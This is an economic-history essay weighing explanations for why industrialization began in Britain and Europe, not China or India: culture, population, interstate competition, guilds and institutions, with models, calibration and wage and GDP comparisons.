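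Still, the subscribers were not mainly engineers. In Besançon, where a list of 137 of them survives, half were clergy or nobles, and only 17% were professionals, merchants or manufacturers. France also borrowed most of its early industrial techniques from Britain. The study is therefore good evidence that an educated elite helped towns adopt new techniques, but it provides little evidence about how the British came to invent them. On its own, it also can't distinguish Mokyr's explanation from McCloskey's, because people in towns with many *Encyclopédie* readers may also have respected manufacturers more.

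General education looks less important than people today think. Nearly all Scandinavians could read by 1800, yet they were among the poorest people in Europe.

### A quarter of a million books

Culture is hard to measure because nobody surveyed people's attitudes in 1700. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) looked for those attitudes in books, using computers to analyze the language of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They measured how much each work dealt with science, religion, political economy or industry, and how strongly it expressed a belief in progress.

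"Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress in the Run-up to the Industrial Revolution" finds that the language of science began to separate from the language of religion in the mid-eighteenth century. It also finds that works combining science with political economy became more oriented toward progress during the Enlightenment. So did works about industry from the eighteenth century, especially those that combined science and political economy. This is close to Mokyr's prediction that belief in progress would be strongest where science meets practical affairs.

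The evidence on whether belief in progress came before growth differs between versions of Almelhem and colleagues' study. In the 2023 version, which used 173,031 works, science and religion began to separate in the late seventeenth century, and industrial works were already more progress-oriented in that century. The published version dates both changes later, closer to the Industrial Revolution, which makes it easier to argue that people came to believe in progress because they could see it happening. Mokyr himself suggests that better harvests may have strengthened the belief.

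Another computer analysis, *A Macroscope of English Print Culture, 1530-1700*, covers 57,863 earlier texts. It finds that religious and political writing gradually became more scholarly and economic subjects more prominent, so some of the cultural change began before 1700. Neither study provides much evidence about artisans who seldom wrote books, or about whether authors' beliefs changed what people did in workshops.

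### Which minds count

In Kremer's model, everyone has the same chance of inventing something. If Mokyr is right, invention depends on how many people try to improve techniques and can learn from one another. If 2% of Britain's roughly 5 million workers in 1801 were skilled artisans, there would have been 100,000 of them. A country with five times as many workers but only 0.2% in such trades would have had 50,000.

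Small differences in average ability between populations could also greatly change the number of exceptional people. Suppose mechanical ability follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If better food or training raises the average to 101, the number of people who score above 140 rises by about 50%. Without that improvement, the country would need a population about 50% larger to have as many. Mokyr uses a similar calculation to explain how a modest British advantage could produce many more first-rate mechanics, though nobody knows whether mechanical ability followed such a curve.

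Communication matters as much as numbers. In the furnace example, 1,000 ironmasters who divide up the 59,049 combinations and share their results can test them all in 59 weeks. If the same 1,000 work in 100 isolated groups of ten, each group needs about 114 years. The population and effort are the same, but most of the experiments repeat what other groups have already done.

Kremer counted everyone who could learn from anyone else, however slowly. As knowledge became easier to get, people learned from each other faster, so the number effectively working together could grow much faster than the population. This may help explain why British productivity sped up more than world population growth would predict. No one has measured how many improvers there were over the centuries or how easily people could reach them, so we can't say how much of the acceleration this explains.

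A large population still helps, because it contains more potential artisans and scientists and makes knowledge cheaper to spread. Setting the type for an encyclopedia costs the same for 80 readers as for 8,000, but only the larger group can pay for it.

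## Competition among European states

Many historians think Europe's division into many states, which Eric Jones called the states system, helped its economy grow. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) counts 114 independent European states in 1300, leaving out many of the smallest, and Europe's states fought each other for much of the next five centuries. If ideas are worth more when more people share them, a single European empire should have been the best place to have them, because an inventor could have sold a machine from Lisbon to Warsaw under one law, without paying duty at any border. Historians have at least four mechanisms in mind by which division could have helped growth, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

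### Leaving, publishing abroad and carrying on elsewhere

A king can tax only the people and money that stay in his kingdom. Jones, in *The European Miracle*, argued that European rulers learned to offer order and fair courts because their best taxpayers could leave. A merchant deep inside an Asian empire had nowhere to go. Karayalcin (2005), in *Divided We Stand, United We Fall*, built a model of this argument in which selfish rulers tax less and provide more services when capital can move to a neighboring state. The model also implies that an empire treats its subjects better while it is still competing for them than after it has absorbed its rivals. Consistent with this, the early Ottomans generally charged lower taxes than the Balkan and Middle Eastern states they conquered, and taxes in Mughal India rose steadily during the seventeenth century.

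Competition for taxpayers can't have worked by keeping taxes low, because Europeans paid far more tax than the Chinese. In 1776 the central government collected about 7 grams of silver per person in China, 61 in France and 180 in England. The English were richer than the Chinese, but nowhere near 25 times richer. Competition may still have discouraged kings from seizing property arbitrarily, or made them give more in return for taxes.

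Thinkers could also move abroad or publish their books there. In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr cites Galileo, whose banned *Dialogue* came out again in Strasbourg in 1635 and whose last great work appeared in Leiden in 1638. Spinoza's publisher printed one of his books in Amsterdam but put "Hamburg" on the title page to mislead the censors.

No European ruler could stop exploration, or any other line of work, across the whole continent. Columbus found money in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. Sometimes nobody had to move, because people in another country were already working on the same thing. In China, the Ming court sent expensive fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century, then ended the voyages when opinion at court changed, and there was no other Chinese ruler to take them over.

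### War as a tournament

The remaining mechanism is war, which gives rulers a reason to improve their weapons. But some wars led to far more improvement than others. Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, explains the difference with a model of two rulers competing for a prize worth P, such as land, trade or glory. Each must first pay a fixed cost, b, to set up an army, a navy and a tax system. They then raise resources z₁ and z₂, at a cost per unit of c₁ and c₂. These costs are mostly political, since taxes and conscription provoke resistance. Ruler 1 wins with probability z₁/(z₁ + z₂). If ruler 2 has the higher costs, both choose to fight only when

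P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

and between them they then raise P/(c₁ + c₂) units.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and both rulers have costs of 1 per unit. Both will fight for any prize of at least 40, so they go to war and raise 50 units in total. If ruler 2's costs are 3 instead, he would fight only for a prize of at least 160, so he stays out. Ruler 1 then takes the prize unopposed and has no reason to improve his guns. If both have costs of 3 and the prize is worth 60, they still fight but raise only 10 units in total.

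Hoffman assumes that armies learn mainly by fighting, and that each unit of resources works like a ticket in a lottery for a better weapon or tactic. Sustained improvement in gunpowder weapons then requires four conditions:

1. Rulers keep going to war, which they do when the prize is valuable, the fixed cost is low and their political costs are similar.
2. They spend heavily on it.
3. They fight mostly with gunpowder, which was new enough to improve a great deal, and not with older technologies such as mounted archers or galleys.
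4. They can acquire the latest innovations cheaply.

Hoffman finds that only western Europe met all four conditions throughout the early modern period. Japanese soldiers discovered how to keep up continuous musket fire about twenty years before Europeans did, but the Tokugawa shoguns unified Japan in the early seventeenth century and then had nobody to fight. China was at war with foreign enemies for 56% of the years from 1500 to 1799, slightly more than France or England. Excluding wars against nomads, the figure is 3%. Early guns were of little use against horsemen who could ride off into the grasslands of central Eurasia.

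European weapons improved quickly for the time. The English navy's firepower, relative to the labor and capital it used, rose by 0.4% a year between 1588 and 1680, when productivity in most major industries grew by 0.1% or less. The firing rate per French infantryman rose at least sixfold between 1600 and 1750, partly because bayonets allowed musketeers to replace pikemen.

This is good evidence about why Europeans conquered so much of the world, but it is less useful for explaining the Industrial Revolution. Military technology contributed something, since the machine that bored the cylinders for Watt's steam engines grew out of Wilkinson's work on cannon, but the jenny and the water-frame owed nothing to war. Europe's main powers also fought less as industrialization approached. On average they were at war 71% of the time between 1550 and 1600, and 29% of the time between 1750 and 1800.

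### Rome without a successor

The western Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century and nobody rebuilt it. China's Han dynasty had also collapsed, in 220, but the Sui dynasty reunited the country in 589. In *Escape from Rome*, Scheidel (2020) considers this difference decisive. He accepts that institutions, overseas trade and culture all contributed to modern growth, but he traces all of them to the lack of a European empire after Rome.

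*Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Scheidel's book, explains the argument (Koyama 2021). In China each new dynasty could restore the land tax. In western Europe the Roman tax system gradually disappeared, so kings had to bargain with their nobles for money and soldiers, and parliaments grew out of this bargaining. Landowners controlled most of the soldiers, the Church controlled religion, and some cities governed themselves. Anyone who wanted to rebuild the empire would have had to subdue them all.

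Scheidel looks for moments when a small change in events might have produced a second Rome, and he finds no likely ones. The best chance came in the sixth century, when the emperor Justinian sent armies from Constantinople to retake Italy and North Africa. Justinian had too few soldiers to hold much of the west, and plague soon struck. Later, states joined forces against any ruler who came close to dominating Europe, including Louis XIV and Napoleon.

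Scheidel's argument is persuasive about why the empire never returned, but Europe had been divided for some 1,300 years before the Industrial Revolution, and for many of those years it was poorer than China. The fall of Rome may have been necessary, but it can't explain the timing, or why Britain came first, since France and Germany were part of the same divided Europe. The claim that every other cause depended on division is also very hard to test, because there was no united Europe after Rome to compare with the divided one. Koyama largely agrees with Scheidel but concedes that we don't know "how much it mattered".

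### Mountains, farmland and the steppe

The geographer Jared Diamond popularized the idea that mountains and jagged coasts kept Europe divided. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. About 33% of China's traditional farming region lies above 1,000 meters, compared with about 6% of Europe. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) used a simulation to test whether the position of the mountains mattered more than their number.

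1. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometers, about a day's walk. In 1000 BC each hexagon is a separate state.
2. In every five-year period, neighboring hexagons may come into conflict. Fertile ones do so more often, because they are more tempting to conquer.
3. If the two belong to different states, the state with more productive land in total is likelier to win and take the disputed hexagon. Rough ground, heat and cold make a stalemate more likely.
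4. Hexagons on a border may break away, especially from states with long borders and in difficult terrain.

A state with three times its rival's farm output has a 75% chance of winning on flat land in a mild climate. On terrain rougher than 90% of the world's hexagons, its chance falls to 25%, and neither side gains anything two-thirds of the time.

They ran the simulation 30 times, up to AD 1500. They measured unity with an index that equals 1 when one state rules everything and 0.2 when five equal states share the land. China passed 0.5 after about 1,500 years and approached 1 by the end, while Europe was still at around 0.2. They then removed the geographical differences to see which ones mattered.

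| Differences left in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Barriers and farmland | China unifies and Europe stays divided |
| Barriers only (all land equally fertile) | Almost the same |
| Farmland only (no obstacles from terrain, climate or sea) | China unifies first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Neither | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

North China has a large, fertile plain, and whoever controlled it could overpower the other regions. Europe's fertile land is more scattered, and the Alps and Pyrenees separate Italy and Spain from France. The simulated Europe therefore usually ends up with several medium-sized states.

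But the simulation makes Chinese unity look too secure. China was actually united for only 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BC to 1911. Transport doesn't explain its unity well either. *Networks and the Resilience and Fall of Empires* (2018) models the travel routes of the Roman and Chinese empires and removes every link longer than a day's journey. A large part of the Roman network stays connected, mostly because of the sea, while the Chinese network breaks into pieces of 20 places or fewer.

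Ko and colleagues think the threat from the steppe explains why China unified and Europe stayed divided. Nomads repeatedly attacked China from the north, and even Guangzhou, on the south coast, is almost as close to the steppe as Vienna is. A small northern state could not afford to defend itself alone, so the regions behind it had good reason to pool their taxes and soldiers. Europe faced weaker attacks from several directions, including Scandinavia, North Africa and Central Asia. One imperial army could not cover all these fronts, so local rulers were better placed to organize defense.

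They found that each extra nomadic attack per decade went with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance of Chinese unity in the long run. China suffered 2.5 attacks per decade on average, which implies a chance of unity about 16 to 21 points higher than with no attacks. Cold and drought set off many of the attacks, so the pattern probably did not arise only because united empires provoked the nomads. But nomads could also split China, as the Jurchen did when they took the north from the Song dynasty in 1127.

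### India, China and the price of war

Eighteenth-century India is a serious problem for the theory. As the Mughal Empire broke up, its successor states fought almost constantly, used gunpowder, and hired soldiers in an open market. Yet most of the new weapons and tactics came from Europe. Hoffman replies that India did not meet the second condition. The new states struggled to gain control of tax revenue held locally, and quarrels within ruling families made victory worth less, because a winner might soon lose his throne. This is like the last case in the example above, where both rulers fight but raise few resources.

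That explanation is plausible, but Hoffman has no data on Indian tax revenues, so he can't show that India's political costs were high enough. The explanation also applies only to weapons. Indian merchants and craftsmen could move from one state to another, so by Jones's argument India should also have gained from being divided.

China also had long periods of division, including 475–221 BC, most of the years from 220 to 589, and 1127–1279. During the last of these, Chinese soldiers were developing early gunpowder weapons. The historian Tonio Andrade, whose work Koyama discusses, points out that China was often divided and often at war before 1683, and he agrees that rivalry drove military innovation. Chinese history therefore supports a link between rivalry and better weapons, but none of these periods led to an industrial revolution.

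Division was also expensive. Europe's major powers spent 40 to 80% of their budgets directly on their armies and navies. Borders raised the cost of trade. If a merchant pays a 2% duty at each of twelve borders, the goods become about 27% more expensive.

However, Europe suffered fewer catastrophes than China. On very rough estimates, Ko and colleagues count two European wars before 1750 that killed more than five million people, compared with five in China, where a war could bring down the government of the whole country. Their model suggests that China's lower taxes let its population grow faster in peacetime, but its losses were worse when the empire failed. This fits Broadberry and Wallis's finding that economies did better in the long run mainly by shrinking less. Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Bin Wong also argue that war pushed European manufacturing into towns and toward methods that used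 more capital. If so, war may have contributed to the demand for machines that Allen attributes to high wages.

### Many states, one market for ideas

Mokyr accepts that political division was not sufficient, citing India, the Middle East and Africa. In most divided regions, he argues, each inventor or author could reach only a small market. In 1769 Boulton told Watt that it was not worth making his engine for three counties, but well worth making it "for all the world". Authors also needed a large market, and European scholars had one because they shared Latin, a classical education and, in the Republic of Letters, a habit of testing each other's claims. Physicians across Europe first condemned and later accepted the English doctor William Harvey's claim that blood circulates.

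The reply is good, but a common language can't be the whole explanation, because Indian scholars also used Sanskrit and Persian across many states. Printing, which was rare in India before 1800, may have mattered more.

The same population may innovate more when it is split among competing states that exchange ideas. Suppose 100 million people have 100 useful ideas a year, and any government suppresses half the ideas it comes across. A single empire keeps 50. If the same people live in five equal states that decide independently, and an idea permitted in one state eventually spreads to all of them, the chance that all five suppress a given idea is 1 in 32, so about 97 survive. Even if war destroyed a third of these, about 65 would remain. But if the five states exchange nothing, each has only 20 ideas and keeps ten.

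Real governments don't decide independently. Catholic rulers often banned the same books, so the gain from division was probably smaller than if they had decided independently. The economist Nils-Petter Lagerlöf built a growth model around a similar trade-off, in which unity gives innovators the benefits of scale and division gives them stronger incentives.

In Kremer's terms, Europe's division would have raised research productivity without adding any people. But states can also be too small. The city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy grew rich, but many eventually could not afford to defend themselves against larger neighbors.

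## Models in which institutions decide what a large population yields

Institutions, culture and rivalry between states could all have mattered without making population irrelevant. Mokyr and Voth (2009), in *Understanding growth in Europe 1700–1870*, point out that Kremer's model treats a person's chance of having a bright idea as roughly constant. Several economists have dropped that assumption. In most of their models, more people can still mean more ideas, but institutions affect how many people look for ideas and how many others hear of the results.

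In Kremer's simple model, technology grows at the rate g × p, where p is population and g is research productivity. The combined position makes g depend on institutions, I:

growth rate of technology = g(I) × p

Suppose a large country has 200 million people, and 1% of them work on improving techniques. Each gets one useful result a year, but only 10% of the results spread beyond the workshop, which gives 200,000 shared results a year. A small country has 10 million people, but 5% of them work on techniques and 50% of their results spread, which gives 250,000. The small country produces more shared results with a twentieth of the people because, under its institutions, the average person contributes 25 times as many. A country with both the large population and the better institutions would produce 5 million a year.

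### Institutions as a multiplier or a ceiling

In this example, institutions multiply the effect of population. If the large country's population doubles, its shared results double to 400,000. Bad institutions keep most of the extra results from spreading, but never all of them, so extra people always help. Better institutions also help more in a larger population. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of results that spread adds 200,000 shared results a year in the large country and only 50,000 in the small one.

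Institutions could instead set a ceiling, c:

growth rate of technology = the smaller of g × p and c(I)

If a royal board in the large country must approve every new technique and approves at most 50,000 a year, the country gets 50,000 a year whether it has 200 million people or 400 million. A threshold is the extreme case, in which the law forbids new techniques altogether and none of the 200,000 results can be used until the law changes, when all of them become usable.

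Real rules can work either way. A patent fee of £100 discourages some inventors but not others, so it lowers g. A guild that can forbid any new machine in its trade sets a ceiling. Which form is closer to the truth matters because adding people to a country already at its ceiling achieves nothing.

Charles Jones, whose research equation Kremer borrowed, used the multiplying form in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*. He adds institutions such as property rights to the feedback between people and ideas. These institutions determine what share of output goes to inventors, and so how much effort people put into inventing. His simulation suggests that a rise in this share was arguably the most important factor in the change to modern growth. But Jones takes the share as given, so his model doesn't explain why it rose. The early values for the share can only be guesses, because nobody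 recorded what inventors earned in 1500.

### Do the rules respond to population?

If institutions raised research productivity, g, it matters what changed the institutions. Suppose g is proportional to population, p, raised to some power β. Technology then grows in proportion to p × p^β, or p^(1+β).

- If β is 0, institutions vary for reasons unrelated to population. Kremer needs something like this for their effects to average out over the long run.
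- If β is one half, a larger population also brings better institutions, and doubling it makes technology grow 2.8 times as fast.
- If β is −1, crowding harms institutions just enough to cancel the benefit of having more inventors.

A historian studying the second case would see new laws or guilds appear, and growth speed up soon afterwards. Population would be the deeper cause, although crediting the institutions would be natural and in a sense correct. If the institutions instead changed because of a lucky battle or a church's rules about marriage, the take-off was contingent and could have come centuries earlier or later with the same number of people.

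### Learning from someone else's father

Before there were technical schools, most craftsmen learned by working for a master. This arrangement had an obvious weakness. A master could accept a boy, use him as cheap labor and teach him very little, and the boy's parents might not find out for years. De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2017), in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, built a growth model around this problem. They compare four arrangements, which differ in who punishes a master who cheats:

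- **Family:** nobody does, so parents teach their own sons.
- **Clan:** relatives punish him, so boys can also learn from uncles and cousins.
- **Guild:** the other masters in the trade do. They also limit the number of apprentices in order to keep their own incomes up.
- **Market:** courts enforce the contract, and the state stops masters from restricting entry.

Craftsmen in the model differ in what it costs them to make things. The average cost is 1/k, where k is the level of knowledge. Apprentices can't tell in advance which master is best, so they learn from m masters and keep the best method they have seen. If the masters are a random selection, the lowest cost among them averages 1/(mk), so learning from two masters instead of one halves an apprentice's expected cost. Young craftsmen also have ideas of their own, whose quality relative to existing knowledge is ν (nu). With masters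 chosen at random, knowledge in the next generation is

k′ = (m + ν)k

This equation applies to guilds and markets. A clan does worse with the same number of teachers, because a boy's uncles all learned from the same older relatives and know much the same things. A second uncle can add only his own new ideas. If nobody in the clan has any, knowledge doesn't grow, however many uncles there are.

In the numerical version of their model, De la Croix and colleagues set the cost of training so that clans and guilds provide the same number of masters, which isolates the benefit of learning from unrelated people.

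| Arrangement | Masters per apprentice | Productivity growth per 25 years | Population growth per 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.00 | 0.29% | 0.86% |
| Clan | 1.06 | 0.30% | 0.91% |
| Guild | 1.06 | 2.14% | 6.43% |
| Market | 1.08 | 2.87% | 8.60% |

A figure of 1.06 means that about six apprentices in a hundred learn from a second master. Because of this small difference, productivity rises by about 53% over 500 years under guilds, compared with 6% under clans. But even the market rate is slow compared with British TFP growth during the Industrial Revolution, which was nearly 8% per 25 years in 1780–1831 by Crafts's estimate. The model therefore addresses how Europe's craftsmen got ahead before 1750 more than why growth accelerated afterwards.

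The model's equation for knowledge has no term for population. A country with ten times as many craftsmen learns no faster, so the model is not really a version of g × p. Population grows because technology improves, as in any Malthusian economy. Regions with guilds therefore become both more advanced and more crowded. Technology and population are then correlated across regions, even though population caused none of the difference in technology.

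This result assumes that, however skilled the average craftsman is, there is always somebody far better to copy. That probably understates the value of having more people. De la Croix and colleagues concede that the assumption, taken literally, means someone already knew every useful technique at the beginning of time. They show that capping knowledge gives similar results for a while. But real trades have a limited number of members. If costs vary as the model assumes, the best of ten craftsmen has on average a tenth of the typical cost, and the best of 1,000 has a thousandth. Those figures are extreme, but a small trade would surely run out of better methods to copy sooner than a large one.

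### How many people it takes to start a guild

Population also plays a role in de la Croix and colleagues' explanation of why some societies adopted guilds. They assume that the cost per family of setting up a guild falls as population density rises. A village with two blacksmiths, for example, can hardly have a blacksmiths' guild. A society therefore adopts guilds once its population passes some threshold.

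The threshold is higher for a society with clans because clans already provide some training outside the immediate family, so replacing them with guilds brings a smaller gain. Europe may therefore have adopted guilds because it started with training within the immediate family, a worse system than clans.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family-based and a clan-based society both start with 10 million people, and that the first adopts guilds at 20 million and the second at 40 million. At the growth rates in the table, the first reaches its threshold in about 2,000 years and the second in about 3,800. Once the first has guilds, its population doubles in under 300 years. If part of the cost of guilds remains however dense the population becomes, the clan-based society may never adopt them, and its institutions would then impose a limit that population growth alone could not remove.

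Population is therefore only part of the deeper cause here. It affects when a society reaches its threshold, but the height of that threshold depends on the existing family system. De la Croix and colleagues trace Europe's small families partly to the Church, which discouraged practices that held kin groups together, a cause unrelated to the number of potential inventors.

China is an awkward case for the threshold because it had so many people. De la Croix and colleagues suggest that the relevant density is that of craftsmen in towns, where European craftsmen were more concentrated. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Nobody knows how high either threshold was, so if a society failed to adopt guilds, one can always say that it had too few craftsmen in its towns.

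The model also can't explain why Europe then moved from guilds to markets. By the same logic, Europeans should have been slow to make this move, because guilds were already working well. De la Croix and colleagues reply that the move was easy for people who already used impersonal organizations. If so, whether a society adopts an institution can depend heavily on the ones it had before, and population may have little to do with the later steps.

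### Guilds that refuse machines

In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, Desmet, Greif and Parente (2017) model guilds as an obstacle to growth. They think explanations based on market size leave out the skilled craftsmen who would lose income when a new machine arrived. In their theory, industrialization depends on how strongly towns with guilds compete with one another, rather than on market size.

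In another invented example of how this can happen, a town's weavers sell £1,000 of cloth a year and their wool costs nothing. A new loom would let the town halve the price of cloth.

1. If the town is isolated, cheaper cloth raises sales by only 20%, because people need only so many shirts. Half the price times 1.2 times the sales brings in £600. The weavers stand to lose, and their guild blocks the loom.
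2. Now put a rival town a few miles away. Halving the price also wins over the rival's customers, and sales triple. The town takes in £1,500, which is enough to pay the weavers what they earned before and leave £500 over.
3. If the rival adopts the loom first, the weavers lose their customers anyway. Blocking the loom no longer protects them.

If the isolated town's population doubled, its weavers would still resist the loom, because they would sell £2,000 of cloth without it and expect only £1,200 with it. Such resistance limits what a larger population can achieve, and competition raises that limit.

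The relevant rivals here are towns, not states, so a united country like China can have plenty of competition. How much it has depends on how cheaply customers in one town can buy from another.

Desmet and colleagues calibrated their model with historical data on competition between towns. The model gave roughly the right timing for both England and China, which industrialized nearly two centuries apart. A theory based on market size alone would predict that China industrialized first.

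In this theory, population affects guild resistance indirectly. As a country fills up, new towns appear and the distances between them shrink. A canal or the end of a toll has the same effect without extra people. England had far fewer people than China, so total population can't explain why its towns competed. If the density of towns mattered most, population growth still helped to start industrialization, but by changing where people lived and traded rather than by increasing the number of inventors.

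Guilds had already declined so far in England that they may have mattered less there than the theory requires. But other groups could also resist machines, as the spinners who smashed Hargreaves's jennies did. The argument about competition applies to any group that controlled a single town.

The two accounts of guilds conflict less than they appear to, because a guild may spread existing skills well and still fight a machine that makes those skills worthless. De la Croix and colleagues leave new products out of their model, but acknowledge that guilds would have a further reason to obstruct products that are close substitutes for their own. Guilds could therefore have sped up progress in 1300 and slowed it in 1700.

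### Empires first, divided continents later

Empires led in technology for much of history, yet the Industrial Revolution began in divided Europe. Lagerlöf (2014), in *Population, technology and fragmentation*, tried to explain both facts with one model. In it, a united region benefits from its scale, while rivalry gives states an incentive to invest in technology but also leads to waste, such as spending on armies. The model finds that unity is better for growth at an early stage of development and division is better later.

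The advantage can shift from empire to division only if some cost of division matters less, or some benefit matters more, as the economy develops. Population growth alone could cause this shift. Suppose a divided continent has two states, and each needs 2 million people to man and supply its army. Everyone else is 50% more inventive than they would be in an empire, and ideas cross the border freely.

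| Population (millions) | Inventive effort in an empire | Inventive effort in two rival states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | (10 − 4) × 1.5 = 9 |
| 12 | 12 | (12 − 4) × 1.5 = 12 |
| 20 | 20 | (20 − 4) × 1.5 = 24 |

With 10 million people, the armies take too large a share of the population and the empire does better, but with 20 million the same armies take a smaller share and division does better. Bigger states usually have bigger armies, so population growth may not shift the advantage to division this easily. If rivals kept a fixed 40% of their people in military work, the empire would do better at every population size in this example.

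Lagerlöf compares united and divided regions, but in the model population growth does not determine whether a region is united or divided. A simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues gives some reason to treat division as independent of population, because topography alone was enough to keep Europe divided in it.

If Lagerlöf is right and geography kept Europe divided, then geography explains why Europe had the more useful kind of politics, and the stage of development explains why it became useful only late. This partly answers the objection that Europe was divided for 1,300 years before the Industrial Revolution, because division could have been a burden for many of those years. But the answer works only if division became an advantage at about the right time, and historians have no independent estimate of when that should have happened.

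### Fitting models to dates we already know

Economists calibrate a model by choosing its unknown numbers so that it reproduces known facts. Calibration helps check whether a mechanism could have been strong enough to cause an event, but it is much weaker evidence that the mechanism did cause it, particularly when the event happened only once.

In "Clans, Guilds, and Markets", de la Croix and colleagues explain how they chose their model's numbers. They set the quality of new ideas to match population growth between 10,000 BC and AD 1000. Then, assuming that Europe adopted guilds in 1250, they looked for the training cost that would make western Europe pull ahead of China as fast as historical estimates suggest.

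Angus Maddison's figures imply that productivity grew 2.5 percentage points per generation faster in western Europe than in China between 1000 and 1500. Newer figures from Broadberry, Guan and Li put the gap at 4.8 points. The model matches the first gap with 1.15 masters per apprentice and the second with 1.29, but nobody has measured the true number. Because the model can fit either gap, fitting one is not much evidence for it. The exercise does answer the possible objection that guilds could have had a large effect only if apprentices had an absurd number of teachers.

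A tougher test is to set the training cost using the years before 1500 and then check the model against later years. Europe has guilds throughout the period after 1500, so the gap should widen. With the cost that fits Maddison's earlier figures, the model's equations give a gap of about 5 points per generation for 1500–1820, compared with an estimate of 2.4 from his data. With the newer figures, they give nearly 10 points, compared with an estimate of 7.4. De la Croix and colleagues note that the model overshoots Maddison's figures and suggest that Europe may have left the family system before 1250. That could be true, but it means changing an assumption after seeing the result.

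Desmet and colleagues use data on competition between towns, which is better than choosing a convenient value. However, with two countries, their model has only two dates to match. Many other things also differed between England and China in the right direction, including wages, coal and the power of merchants. A model built on any of these might also match both dates if its builder could adjust a couple of unknown numbers.

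Other models reproduce parts of the same history with different causes. The economist Alex Trew built one that matches the time and place of Britain's take-off. In it, farming improves first around London, demand for manufactures slowly rises, and firms gather in the north, where they begin to innovate once they are large enough. Voigtländer and Voth explain Europe's early rise in incomes by fewer births. Land was plentiful after the Black Death, and in their account this encouraged women to marry later and have fewer children. These mechanisms could all have operated together, but since models with different causes can fit the same history, each model's fit is weaker evidence for its explanation.

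Ko, Koyama and Sng explain in a draft paper that models in which technology depends only on population, A = f(N), imply that the largest economy should take off first. Kremer avoids this problem by letting ideas cross borders. Economists also rescue the theory by adding institutions that favor innovation, X, so that A = f(N, X). But anyone who uses X to explain why China did not come first has to measure it separately, because otherwise X just means whatever China lacked. Ko and colleagues add that historians such as Bin Wong and Kenneth Pomeranz doubt that Chinese and European institutions differed as much as this explanation needs.

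## Why populous China and India did not industrialize first

If population alone determined where industry began, the Industrial Revolution should have started in China. The Chinese had printing, the compass and gunpowder centuries before Europeans did. Joseph Needham, a British biochemist who became a historian of Chinese science, spent much of his life asking why modern science developed in Europe rather than China. Historians now call this the Needham question and usually extend it to industry. A similar question applies to India, whose weavers sold cotton cloth across Asia, Africa and Europe long before Lancashire had cotton mills.

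The figures below for China, India and Europe come from Kremer, who took them from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, so Guinnane's doubts about that atlas apply to them. The British figures are rough modern estimates.

| | Population in 1500 (millions) | Population in 1750 (millions) | Multiple of Britain's population in 1750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 110 | 225 | 32 |
| India | 105 | 175 | 25 |
| Europe | 81 | 140 | 20 |
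| Great Britain | about 3 | about 7 | 1 |

If people everywhere had been equally inventive, China would have produced 32 new ideas in 1750 for every British one. To match China's output, the average Briton therefore had to be 32 times as inventive as the average Chinese person, or 37 times if China had 260 million people, as some recent estimates suggest. A gap that large may be possible, since better institutions gave the small country in an earlier example a 25-fold advantage. But on this reckoning, Britain's smaller population was a huge disadvantage that other causes had to overcome.

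The disadvantage is much smaller if ideas moved freely around Europe. Europeans as a whole would then have needed to be only 1.6 times as inventive as the Chinese. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends largely on which people could learn from one another.

### When incomes diverged

Knowing when Europe pulled ahead helps narrow down the causes. Machines, coal and colonies could explain a gap that opened only after 1800, but not one that was already wide in 1600.

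In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that Europe pulled ahead of China late. He objected that historians compared the whole of China with the richest parts of Europe, and claimed that the Yangzi delta, the region around Shanghai, was as developed as Britain and the Netherlands as late as 1800. Historians who share this view are known as the California School. In *Accounting for the Great Divergence*, Broadberry (2021) agrees that regional differences matter but says the school made its claims without much systematic data. He adds that Pomeranz has since accepted an eighteenth-century date for the divergence.

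Wages were among the first data to count against the late date. Allen, Bassino and colleagues (2011), in *Wages, prices, and living standards in China, 1738–1925*, gathered Chinese wages from building regulations, court cases, guild agreements and the archives of the Dutch East India Company. They then priced a "bare bones" basket of goods, which provides about 1,940 calories a day, mostly from the cheapest local grain, with a little meat, oil, cloth and fuel. For Beijing around 1750, their figures work out like this:

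1. The basket cost 183 grams of silver per person per year. Adding 5% for rent and multiplying by three, for a couple with two small children, gives about 575 grams.
2. A laborer earned about 3.3 grams a day, or roughly 815 grams in a full working year of 250 days.
3. He could therefore buy his family 1.4 baskets.

A laborer in London or Amsterdam could buy about four subsistence baskets, and one in Oxford between two and a half and three. Real wages in Suzhou, Canton, Bengal and Japan were similar to Beijing's. Italian cities had similar wages too, so the exception was north-western Europe rather than Europe as a whole.

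Most Chinese families worked their own or rented land, so laborers' wages may understate what most families lived on. A survey of one county in the delta in the 1930s found that families who lived mainly on farm wages earned 20% less than average. Correcting for a gap of that size would raise the Beijing figure only to about 1.8 baskets. The London figure may be too high, but even if Stephenson is right that London builders earned 20 to 30% less than historians thought, a laborer there could still buy about three baskets.

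Estimates of national income cover a longer period. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, estimated Chinese output from records of farmland, industry, trade and government. Solar (2021), in *China's GDP*, revised an earlier version of their work and got lower figures. The table gives income per head in dollars at 1990 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. The higher Chinese estimates combine Broadberry and colleagues' index with their figure of $600 for 1840. The lower ones are Solar's.

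| Year | Great Britain | Netherlands | China (higher estimate) | China (lower estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 1,045 | 958 | 766 | 600 |
| 1500 | 1,068 | 1,141 | 791 | 637 |
| 1600 | 1,077 | 1,825 | 794 | 632 |
| 1700 | 1,563 | 1,849 | 1,031 | 874 |
| 1800 | 2,080 | 1,974 | 650 | 576 |

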